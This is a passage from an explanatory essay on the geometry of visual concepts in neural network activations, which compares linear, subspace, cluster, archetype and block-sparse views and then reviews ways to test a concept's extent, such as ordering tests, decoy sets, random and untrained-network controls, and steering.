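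### Members on a circle

Suppose a concept has 12 members, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 like the hours on a clock face. Each could be a picture of the same curved stroke, turned 30 degrees further than the one before. The centroid is at the centre of the circle, 1 unit from every member.

A line through the centroid meets the circle at only two points. If we draw it from 9 o'clock to 3 o'clock, the members have these positions:

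| Position on the line | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 | 8, 10 | 7, 11 | 6, 12 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3 |

The members at 6 and 12 share a position although they are on opposite sides of the circle. With one image per position, the trajectory leaves out five of the 12 members. If it happens to include 10, 11, 12, 1 and 2, it will look like a smooth half turn, and the viewer won't know that the other half exists.

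Principal component analysis doesn't help, because projecting the members onto any line through the centre keeps exactly half the variance. A ball around the centroid can contain all the members, but its interior is empty.

A line works for a short piece of the circle. If a cluster contains only 11, 12 and 1, its centroid is 0.09 from the member at 12, and a horizontal line places the three members in the right order, at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A well-chosen line can correctly order the points on any arc up to half the circle. Raising *k* in k-means can therefore make straight trajectories more faithful, but each will show a smaller part of the concept.

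### Single directions

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and each represents one concept. Images that share a concept would then vary within it only in how strongly they show it, and any other differences between them would belong to other concepts. A straight trajectory along the concept's direction would therefore show its whole extent.

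The success of sparse autoencoders is the main evidence for this view in vision. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2026) trained one with 32,000 directions on DINOv2. The autoencoder reconstructed more than 88% of the variance using eight directions for each vector. Some directions formed nearly opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. The autoencoder can only add positive amounts of a direction, so it needs two directions for an axis with two meaningful ends. A straight trajectory should work well along such an axis.

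However, the directions were more alike than random ones would be, which does not fit the idea that they are nearly at right angles. An autoencoder can also reconstruct a curved concept well. For example, it could reconstruct the clock perfectly with 12 directions, one for each hour, but no single direction would show the circle.

The accuracy of linear classifiers is similarly weak evidence that a representation is linear. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that a linear classifier can read a property from a sufficiently rich representation, even a random one. The property may follow a straight line while the whole representation forms a much larger curved surface. Tests on six vision transformers found more structure than in a random representation, but far less than a truly linear one would have.

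A direction fitted to one kind of image may also fail to order another kind. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) compares directions for abstract concepts across very different visual settings and reports "fragmented linearity", although the directions are more consistent in newer models.

Another approach is to feed a sequence of images through a network and measure how much the path of their representations bends. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026), the paths in the output of standard vision transformers were more curved than the paths of the raw pixels. A transformer trained without labels by the DINO method had straighter paths than one trained with labels, but its paths were still more curved than the pixel paths.

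### Flat subspaces

A concept can vary in several directions without being curved. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent each concept as a flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Their method finds these subspaces in two steps:

1. Write each activation vector as a combination of as few other vectors as possible, and group vectors that help to build one another.
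2. Apply principal component analysis to each group, and keep enough components to span it.

The first step can group vectors that are far apart. For example, among the vectors (5, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (6, 3, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 5), the nearest neighbour of (1, 2, 0) is (0, 0, 2), at a distance of 3. But (1, 2, 0) equals (6, 3, 0) minus (5, 1, 0), so the method groups those three vectors in a plane. The other two are multiples of each other and form a line.

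Vielhaben and colleagues argue that flat subspaces are general enough to describe concepts in the last hidden layer, because only linear operations follow it and these can't use more complex structure. They accept that concepts in earlier layers may be curved. Their argument is about what the rest of the network can use, not where a concept's members lie. For example, the clock's members all lie in a plane, but most of that plane is empty.

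They also found that a given share of the network's predictions required far fewer subspaces than single directions. This is partly expected because each subspace can contain several directions.

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a few dimensions can be enough. Up to layer 11, linear decoders recovered geometric information from DINOv2 almost as well from eight dimensions as from all of them. For models trained to fill in masked parts of images, a non-linear decoder did substantially better than a linear one through most layers. Curvature could explain this gap, but so could the non-linear decoder's ability to combine information from neighbouring patches.

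If a concept is a flat subspace, a straight trajectory is accurate but incomplete. Images along one line might show stripes getting wider but miss changes in their colour. The investigator can draw one line for each principal component, or show a grid of images for two components at a time. The subspace has no edges, so the investigator must use the concept's members to decide how far each line should go.

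### Balls, and clusters of any shape

K-means treats a concept as a ball, since membership depends on distance from a centroid. If the members spread equally in all directions, no line through the centroid is better than any other. Balls may suit the classes that a network learns to separate, since class representations may collapse into a simple arrangement late in training, as *Capsule Lens* notes. For concepts that split into groups, Mikriukov and colleagues fit a mixture of normal distributions, which allows several overlapping clouds. The investigator would then need a line for each cloud.

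In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) treat a concept as a *manifold*, a possibly curved surface with few dimensions, without assuming that it is flat or round. They represent it by the activation vectors that lie on it. They took about 316,000 vectors of 768 numbers from each layer, used UMAP to reduce each to 50 numbers, and clustered the results with the HDBSCAN algorithm.

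HDBSCAN groups points that are connected through dense regions. It replaces the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: the distance itself, and each point's distance to its own *k*th nearest neighbour. This moves isolated points farther from everything else. The algorithm then joins all the points with the shortest network of links and removes the longest links first. Groups that stay connected over a wide range of link lengths become clusters, and points that drop out are labelled noise. On the clock, each hour is 0.52 from the next, so a chain of short links can join the whole circle into one cluster.

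A single centroid can't describe a cluster of arbitrary shape, so the method uses several *exemplars*, which are points from the cluster's densest parts. If the clock's exemplars are its members at 12, 3, 6 and 9, every member is within 0.52 of one of them.

Membership is a matter of degree and depends on three quantities:

- The distance score is 1 divided by the distance to the cluster's nearest exemplar, scaled so that the scores for all clusters add up to 1.
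- The density score measures how early a point would join a cluster as the required density falls, from 0 when the cluster first appears to 1 at its densest level.
- The probability of belonging to any cluster at all is lower for points in sparse regions.

For each cluster, the method multiplies the square root of the distance score by the square of the density score. It scales the results to add up to 1 across clusters, then multiplies each by the probability that the item belongs to any cluster. Suppose a checked shirt is 1 unit from an exemplar of "stripes" and 3 units from an exemplar of "checks", which gives it distance scores of 0.75 and 0.25. If its density scores are 0.5 and 0.2 and its probability of belonging to any cluster is 0.625, its memberships are about 0.57 for stripes and 0.05 for checks. The remaining 0.375 is the probability that it is noise.

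*Beyond Scalars* compares this method with three others on four vision transformers: CLIP, DINO, MAE (which learns to reconstruct missing parts of images), and one trained with class labels. The test assumes that neighbouring layers organise images most similarly. For each layer, the researchers found the other layer with the most similar concept memberships and checked whether it was a neighbour. The table gives the fraction of layers that passed, first for patch vectors and then for the vector that summarises the whole image.

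| Vectors | Assumed shape | Labels | CLIP | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Single directions | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Patches | Flat subspaces | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Patches | Balls | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Patches | Density clusters | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Whole image | Single directions | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Whole image | Flat subspaces | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
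| Whole image | Balls | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Whole image | Density clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Density clusters scored best or tied for best everywhere except on DINO's patches, where single directions had a perfect score. This fits the straighter paths in DINO's representations, but the lead is small, since the difference between 0.90 and 1.00 is about one of the 11 layers compared. Balls tied with density clusters on patches in two of the four models, so these results are only modest evidence for curved concepts. Density clusters had a clearer advantage on whole images.

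The test is also indirect, because a method can find similar groups in neighbouring layers without getting their shapes right. The four methods differ in how they calculate membership as well as in the shape they assume.

HDBSCAN classified many points as noise, especially in early layers. Vielhaben and colleagues suspect that some belonged to real concepts with too few examples, because the amount of computation required limited the number of vectors. UMAP's distortions also affect the clusters. In the late layers of the network trained with labels, the reduced vectors were less faithful to the originals. The clusters there looked well separated but were less consistent between runs, so clear separation after UMAP doesn't guarantee a real boundary.

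For clusters like these, the investigator can move from one exemplar to the next instead of sampling equally spaced points on a line. Soft memberships can also show where a straight line leaves one concept and where it enters another.

### Mixtures of extreme examples

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that concepts are bounded regions around extreme examples, called *archetypes*. The idea comes from how attention works in a transformer, where several parts called heads run in parallel. Each head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, so its output stays inside the region with those vectors at its corners. The network then adds the outputs of all the heads.

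Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their *Minkowski sum*. If one head can produce any point between (0, 0) and (4, 0), and another any point between (0, 0) and (0, 3), their sums fill a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 units high. According to the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, a layer's activation vectors form this kind of sum, with only a few groups of archetypes contributing to each vector. The vector for an image patch showing part of a rabbit might be the sum of a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions in the picture and a mixture of depths.

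Fel and colleagues report three observations from DINOv2 that fit the hypothesis. Straight lines between patch vectors quickly moved away from real data, while paths through neighbouring vectors stayed close to it. Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did. The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to be active together.

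This evidence is not decisive. Paths through real vectors stay close to the data almost by construction. The result for straight lines counts slightly against the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and should contain those lines. The two are compatible if the data fills only a small part of the region, as it might if each patch uses only a few groups of archetypes. The second result is striking, but describing one image is easier with ten archetypes chosen for it than with directions that must work for the whole dataset. The researchers call their proposal a working hypothesis and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

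If the hypothesis is correct, a straight trajectory should stop at an archetype. Once an activation vector reaches the rabbit archetype, pushing it further in the same direction doesn't make the patch more rabbit-like and moves the vector away from real data. A line through the centroid can also miss most of the archetypes. In a triangle with a rabbit, a fox and a dog at its corners, such a line reaches at most one corner. Showing all three corners and a few mixtures would better show what the concept covers.

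It may be impossible to recover the original regions from one layer's activation vectors, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. For example, the 4-by-3 rectangle is also the sum of two horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3 and a vertical segment of length 3. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the outputs of individual heads to narrow down the possibilities.

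### Blocks of directions

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain how a method that assumes single directions can hide a curved concept. An autoencoder could *capture* the circle of clock hours with a small group of directions that spans the circle's plane and is active for every hour. It could also *tile* the circle, with different directions for different hours. In a third case, *dilution*, many overlapping directions together represent the circle, and no small group of them represents all of it.

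Bhalla and colleagues tested autoencoders on the language model Llama 3.1-8B, using concepts such as days of the week and years. They found mostly dilution, with many directions each responding to a limited range of values. Changing a single direction could therefore push an activation off the curve instead of along it. The same may happen in vision networks, but these experiments don't show that it does. They also caution that the word "manifold" is partly "hope", because nobody has established that real representations meet the strict mathematical definition.

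*Block-sparse featurizers* replace single directions with small groups of directions called blocks. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026; led by Goodfire) introduced three versions. In the simplest, an encoder calculates several coordinates for each block and keeps only the blocks whose coordinates form the longest vectors. A block with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5, so it ranks above a block with coordinates (1, 1), whose length is about 1.4. The length measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates show which variety of the concept it is.

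The researchers compared blocks with single directions by counting the bits each method needed to describe DINOv3's activation vectors to the same accuracy. Choosing three directions from 30,000 takes about 42 bits, while choosing one block of three directions from 10,000 blocks takes about 13. Blocks shorten the description only if their directions tend to be useful together. The descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

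The average block also used about three dimensions, even when it could have used 16. The measure was *stable rank*, the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. A stable rank of 3 means the strongest direction carries a third of the variance, so the best straight line would miss about two-thirds of the variation in a typical block. A line usually captures a far smaller share in the full representation space, because that space also includes variation that belongs to other concepts.

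These results are evidence for multidimensional concepts, but a block could also combine separate concepts that often occur together, such as neckties and beards. The strongest evidence that a block can represent a single property comes from a controlled test in which the researchers rendered 12 three-dimensional models and moved a simulated sun around each one. Across all 12 models, one block followed the amount of sunlight and another followed the shadows.

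InceptionV1 has a real counterpart of the clock in how it represents curves. Researchers had already found separate units for curves at different orientations, and Gorton found more with a sparse autoencoder. In *Structuring Sparsity*, a single block responded to all the orientations, and its output formed a closed loop as the curve rotated through 360 degrees.

This loop is more complicated than a circle. One part of it goes round once per full rotation of the curve and accounts for 59% of the variance, another goes round twice and accounts for 18%, and a third goes round three times and accounts for 12%. The second part is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which explains why some of the original units respond to both.

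Orientation is a single quantity, but each of these three parts needs two dimensions, so together they occupy six. A concept can therefore occupy many more dimensions than it has ways of varying. If the first part is close to a circle, the best straight line captures only about 30% of the variance.

### Walking from neighbour to neighbour

To follow a curved concept, the investigator can take the shortest path through links between nearest neighbours instead of a straight line. Tětková and colleagues used this kind of path to test convexity. The path can run between two archetypes or two very different exemplars, and the investigator can view the real image at each stop.

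If each hour on the clock is linked to the two beside it, one shortest path from 3 to 9 goes through 2, 1, 12, 11 and 10. Its six steps of 0.52 add up to 3.1, compared with 2 for the straight line. The path through 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 is the same length. Either path shows only half the circle, so the investigator has to look for members far from it and draw more paths through them.

The shortest path depends on the number of links. If each hour is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, the path can go from 3 to 4 and then jump straight across to 9. Squaring the distances discourages such jumps, because a step twice as long then adds four times as much to the total, and the path goes round the clock one hour at a time again. With too few links, the concept may break into pieces that no path connects, even if more images would have filled the gaps.

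As with retrieval along a line, it helps to measure distances along a cluster's first few principal components, or within a block, instead of in the full representation space. *Structuring Sparsity* examines a DINOv3 block that covers cabbages and cauliflowers. The researchers chose points along paths through the block's activations and used MACO to make a synthetic image for each one. The images changed smoothly from leaves to florets, and so did real patches from the same parts of the block.

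In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe another block that follows an arch from base to top, in both viaducts and churches. The pictures come from real image patches, not an image generator, so they show variation that the model represents.

A path shows only one sequence at a time, so for concepts that vary in two or more ways, *Structuring Sparsity* uses a Kohonen map, a flexible grid that an algorithm fits to the data while keeping neighbouring grid points close together. The paper fits these grids to blocks in SDXL and generates an image at each point. Neighbouring images of hats had similar brims and crowns, but the rows and columns didn't correspond to separate properties. An investigator can use the grid to see which varieties lie close together, but shouldn't name its axes.

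## How can an account of a concept's extent be tested?

People can see a pattern in almost any row of pictures, so an investigator who has described a line or a region should test the description on new images. One test is to count how many new members of the concept fall inside a fitted region. The investigator can also check whether people can predict where new images fall, whether a group of images is coherent, whether random directions or untrained networks give the same result, and whether the network uses the concept.

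### Putting new images in order

In an ordering test, the investigator picks five new members at well-separated positions on the line, shuffles them and asks someone who hasn't seen the trajectory to put them in order. Five images have 120 possible orders. If the sorter doesn't know which end comes first, the correct order and its reverse both count as right, so a random guess succeeds 1 time in 60. The chance is 1 in 12 with four images and 1 in 360 with six.

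A sorter who swaps two neighbours has still found most of the order. Spearman's rank correlation gives partial credit:

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of images and *d* is the difference between an image's place in the sorter's order and its place on the line. It is 1 for the right order and −1 for the exact reverse. Swapping two neighbours among five images gives 0.9. This sounds impressive, but 10 of the 120 orders score at least 0.9 in one direction or the other, so guessing does this well 1 time in 12. The investigator therefore needs several sets of images or several sorters.

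Having a sorter order the images without instructions tests whether the line has any visible order. To test a description of that order, the investigator should give the sorter the description as the only instruction, such as "from narrow stripes to broad ones". The investigator should choose images at random from the members near each position, not just from those closest to the line.

If people have already rated the images for some property, the investigator can run the test on thousands of images at once. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted a line to labelled training images, projected separate test images onto it, and calculated the rank correlation between the test images' positions on the line and their labels. The table gives averages over seven networks, as well as results for the same networks with random weights, for a non-linear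 readout of the same vectors, and for networks retrained on the property.

| Property | Line, untrained network | Line, trained network | Non-linear readout | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Size of a crowd | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Head nodding up or down | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head turning left or right | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
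| Head tilting sideways | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |

A straight line ordered age, crowd size and nodding almost as well as the non-linear readout. For turning, the non-linear readout did clearly better, so part of the order doesn't follow a straight line. Both did badly for tilting, which suggests the vectors contain little information about it. The networks also differed, with DINOv2 scoring 0.804 for turning and three versions of CLIP scoring between 0.120 and 0.440.

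Sonthalia and colleagues started with a property and looked for its line. In some cases, a line between just two extreme images also gave a useful order. An investigator who already has a centroid line has to guess which property it represents. If the guess is stripe width, the investigator can ask people to rate stripe width in new images and compare the ratings with the images' positions on the line.

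### Testing whether a name is too broad or too narrow

A name can fit every image that activates a unit and still misstate the concept's extent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet". The table compares three ways of scoring possible names.

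| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the unit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit responds to all pets and nothing else. The first score, the share of activating images that fit the name, is equally high for "pet" and "animal". The second, the share of images fitting the name that activate the unit, is equally high for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Overlap is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either, and it is highest for "pet". Studies that show participants only the images that strongly activate a unit use the first score.

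Oikarinen and colleagues used two checks to test the scores themselves. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to make it too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed: overlap, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

A high AUROC for a rare concept is weak evidence that the concept's name has the right breadth. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show stripes, and a unit responds equally to all 100 and to nothing else. Its AUROC is 1. If we remove the labels from half the striped images, the AUROC falls only to 0.997, because those 50 images are a small share of the 9,950 now counted as not striped. The overlap between the labelled images and the images the unit responds to falls from 1 to 0.5.

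### Using a name to predict activations

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tested labels for sparse autoencoder features on synthetic face, tissue and satellite images. GPT-4.1, a model that processes images and text, wrote a label for each feature from examples that activated it and examples that didn't. Using only that label, the model then judged whether each of up to 200 new images matched it. Half of these images activated the feature. The label's *Semantic Label Quality* is the F1 score of these judgments, which would be about 50% for guessing.

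More examples led to better labels. On faces, the score rose from 48.2% with one activating image to 60.9% with 24, so labels based on a single image were no better than guessing. The best part of the activation range depended on the collection:

| Activating images used to write the label | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Above the 50th percentile | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
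| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| The most extreme images | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

On the two real collections, labels from the most extreme images were clearly the worst. A feature for pale staining in tissue, for example, might respond most strongly to empty slides. The extreme images are also less varied, which makes it harder to tell what the whole group has in common. The synthetic faces contain few such outliers.

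Generated pairs of images that differed only in the feature scored 67.2% on faces, where a decoder can remove a hat or a pair of glasses, compared with 65.9% for randomly chosen non-activating images. The pairs scored lower than random images on tissue (60.5% against 68.4%) and satellite pictures (65.2% against 69.6%). Meissen and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what a picture of open water should look like with the water removed.

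Directions trained on known facial attributes provide a check on the measure. The true names scored 88.2% and GPT-4.1's labels 85.2%, so the measure gives high scores when a direction has a clear name. Scores of 60% to 70% for the autoencoder features mean the labels leave out a lot or include too much.

The balanced test images also hide how broad some labels are. On satellite pictures, the average label applied to roughly 71% of activating images and 27% of the others. If few pictures in a collection activate a feature, most of the pictures that such a label fits will not activate it, so the investigator should also test the label on a random sample of the whole collection.

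### Real groups against decoys

A decoy test checks whether a group is coherent without anyone having to name it. A judge sees two sets of examples, one taken from a single cluster and the other with each example taken from a different cluster, and has to pick out the real cluster.

One experiment used this test on clusters of activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each set held 20 short pieces of text, and another language model was the judge. Over 500 trials per method, the judge identified the real set about 97% of the time for k-means clusters and 79% of the time for features from a sparse autoencoder.

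The experimenter says this comparison may be unfair because the judge saw the 20 top-ranked examples from each cluster or feature, however many it contained. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 examples, so the judge saw the top 0.01%. The autoencoder's 65,536 features had about 39 examples each, so the judge saw roughly the top half, including many weak cases. A fairer test would take examples from the same percentiles for both methods.

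For the same reason, the 97% result applies only to the core of each cluster. To test the rest, the investigator can fill the real set with random members of the cluster, then repeat the test with members near its boundary. The decoys should also include similar concepts, such as checks when the cluster represents stripes.

A decoy test also can't determine how finely to divide a concept, because a cluster of zebras and a cluster of all striped things could both pass. The judge was already almost perfect with 64 clusters, one of which contained nouns of many kinds, and improved only slightly with 2,048.

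### Random directions and new seeds

The investigator can use random lines through the same centroid as a control, mixing their trajectories with those from the chosen line and giving them all to sorters who don't know which is which. If the sorters order the random trajectories almost as well, there is little special about the chosen line.

On language models, this control has shown that partly random autoencoders can score about as well as ordinary ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained one version with fixed random directions, which could learn only the rule for when each direction is active. In another, the directions could move only slightly from random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's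 behaviour.

The result means that a high score for interpretability or editing is not enough to show that training found the right directions. It doesn't mean that every direction is as good as any other, because the random versions still learned something. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

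A real grouping should also reappear when the investigator repeats the analysis with a new random seed. Cornet and colleagues, whose method clusters the differences between pairs of activation vectors, tested this by matching each concept with the most strongly correlated concept from another run. On ImageNet photographs in DINOv2, the correlations averaged 0.789 for their method and 0.603 for the best of the sparse autoencoders they tested. In CLIP, a standard autoencoder scored higher than their method, 0.840 to 0.821. Each concept had 6,144 possible partners, so even unrelated runs would score above zero, and repeating the comparison with random directions would show by how much.

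### Untrained networks

Running the same analysis on a network with random weights helps separate what training added from what was already in the images or the network's design. Such a network has learned nothing about stripes, but its activation vectors still depend on the pixels.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this control for CRAFT, a method that extracts concepts from image classifiers. When a ResNet-50 was given random weights, its main concepts for "chain saw" were very different from the trained network's and depended mostly on colour. If an investigator's line runs from dark to light pictures, the same order might appear in an untrained network. The order would be real, but it would be little evidence of what the trained network had learned.

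*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoder features in language models often received similar interpretability scores whether or not the model had been trained. But features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular word fragments, while features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The average score did not reflect this difference, so the investigator should look at the control's examples as well as its score.

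Random inputs provide another control. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) extracted concepts from a trained vision transformer's responses to pure noise, then found the real images that activated each concept most. For many concepts, these images formed a coherent group, and some of the concepts could be used to steer the model. Coherent top images therefore don't show that a concept came from a pattern in the inputs used to extract it.

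### Comparing distances with people's choices

If a cluster is supposed to match a human concept, the investigator can compare its boundary with the one people draw. Vera (2026) did this in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, using data that Lewis and Frank collected from 520 adults. Participants learned a made-up word from one or three pictures, then chose which of 24 other pictures the word also applied to. The three pictures could show, for example, three Dalmatians, three breeds of dog or three different animals.

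Vera computed the centroid of the teaching pictures in eight trained networks, an untrained ResNet-50 and the raw pixels, and measured each test picture's cosine distance from it. The analysis covered the eight test pictures from the same broad category as the teaching pictures. For all eight trained networks, people were less likely to choose pictures farther from the centroid. An increase of one standard deviation in distance lowered the log odds of choosing a picture by between 0.20 and 4.30.

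The untrained network gave −1.10, so each additional standard deviation of centroid distance cut the odds to about a third. This relationship was stronger than in two of the trained networks. Raw pixels gave 0.12, so pixel distance didn't predict people's choices in the same way. Part of the success of centroid distance therefore doesn't depend on training.

The estimates are less certain than they look because there were few test pictures. When Vera allowed the effect of distance to differ between pictures, only five of the eight trained networks still had a clearly negative relationship, as did the untrained network.

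Other comparisons separated trained from untrained networks much better. On two collections of human similarity judgments, seven of the trained networks had correlations with people of between 0.39 and 0.70, while the untrained network had 0.11 on both. Vera's decision rule required only a reliably positive correlation, so the untrained network passed too. The size of the advantage over a control is more informative than whether both correlations are above zero.

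Centroid distance also explained little of how people's choices depended on the set of examples they had seen. After seeing three closely matched examples, such as three Dalmatians, participants applied the word to 1.1% of the more distantly related pictures, such as other kinds of animal, compared with 77.5% after three varied examples. Yet the average distance of these pictures from the centroid fell only from 0.892 to 0.845 in a small version of DINOv2. Based on the overall relationship between distance and choice in that network, this change would raise the rate from 1.1% to only about 2%.

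People seem to have judged how broad the word was by how varied the examples were. A centroid doesn't record variety, and distances to the individual examples didn't account for the effect either. Vera notes that a measure including the spread of the examples might do better. In an exploratory comparison, artificial learners with a fixed threshold for accepting pictures came closer to people's results, with an increase of up to 66.7 percentage points compared with 76.4 for people. The difference is about one picture in 12, so the failure is less complete than the average distances suggest.

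### Steering along a concept vector

The tests so far concern which images go together, not whether the network uses the concept. To test whether it does, the investigator can steer the network by replacing an activation vector *h* with *h* + *αc*, where *c* is a concept vector and *α* sets the size and direction of the change, and then observe the effect on the output.

Cornet and colleagues tried this on CLIP's representation of a Romantic painting of a sailing ship. They set the "Romanticism" concept to zero and increased "Abstract" by the same amount. The real paintings nearest to the new vector were abstract pictures of sailing ships. The abstract style was expected, but the ships are more interesting because they show that the edit kept the subject while changing the style. This single example shows where the vector moved, but not how a later part of a network would respond.

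They did change an output of BART, a language model that normally repeats its input, by suppressing a concept whose strongest examples were names of countries. The model replaced "Rio de Janeiro", a city, with "February". This suggests that "names of countries" is too narrow a description of the concept, which the investigator could test with the names of other cities.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, edited single features in vision transformers. Their procedure has six steps:

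1. Use the autoencoder to break each patch's activation vector into features and reconstruct the vector from them.
2. Record the reconstruction error, which is the original vector minus the reconstruction.
3. Change the strength of the chosen feature.
4. Reconstruct the vector from the changed features.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the original output.

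The fifth step ensures that leaving the features unchanged gives back exactly the original vector. Otherwise, the output could change just because the autoencoder reconstructs vectors imperfectly.

In one example, a classifier built on CLIP recognised a blue jay. When the researchers suppressed a feature for blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach picture in DINOv2. The labels of the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those of the other patches stayed much the same. These are selected examples that the researchers found by exploring features manually. A later version of the paper, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), calls the edits "qualitative".

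Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, tested steering more systematically in LLaVA-NeXT, which answers questions about images. They chose 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes and subtracted the average activation vector of one class from that of the other. They added the result at every image position and asked LLaVA-NeXT questions about the picture. They then used a language model to score how coherent the answers were and how far they had moved towards the new class. People's judgments agreed well with these scores.

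The edits worked, and the answers kept some of the original scene. For example, when the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Vectors computed from class names instead of images did no better than random vectors, so a direction that represents a word does not necessarily affect how the model treats a picture.

Steering worked best in early layers. After layer 12, erasing everything at the image positions barely affected the coherence of the answers, apparently because the model had already moved the information it needed to the text positions. Linear classifiers could still read the image's class from the later layers. An edit that fails there shows only that the model no longer uses that copy of the concept, not that the concept is absent.

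### Why a successful edit doesn't show extent

Suppose the last step of a network computes a class score *w · h* + *b*. Steering changes the score by

*w* · (*h* + *αc*) − *w · h* = *α*(*w · c*),

which doesn't depend on *h*. In the earlier k-means example, the direction (1, −1) separated the striped patches from the others. If *w* and *c* both equal (1, −1) and *α* is 2, the edit adds 4 to the score of the zebra, the lake and the stray patch at (90, 20) alike. It works equally well on all of them, so it can't show which ones the concept covers.

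An edit's effect can vary between images when non-linear layers follow it. Even so, a successful edit does not show where the concept's boundary is. A concept that covers only zebras and one that covers all striped things could have the same direction. An edit can also succeed because the direction includes a second property. The "necktie" vector, for example, added a moustache. A large enough *α* can move any vector to a point that no real image would occupy.

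New images are usually a better test of extent. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The lack of response to the Peruvian and Argentinian images supports the name "Brazil" over "South America". A DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps.

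Steering can still be informative if the investigator repeats the edit on many images from along the line, including some from outside the concept, and compares the effects with those of random vectors of the same length. Suppressing stripes might change the output for zebras and shirts but not for fences. This would mean the network uses stripes differently in fences, although fences could still belong to the cluster.
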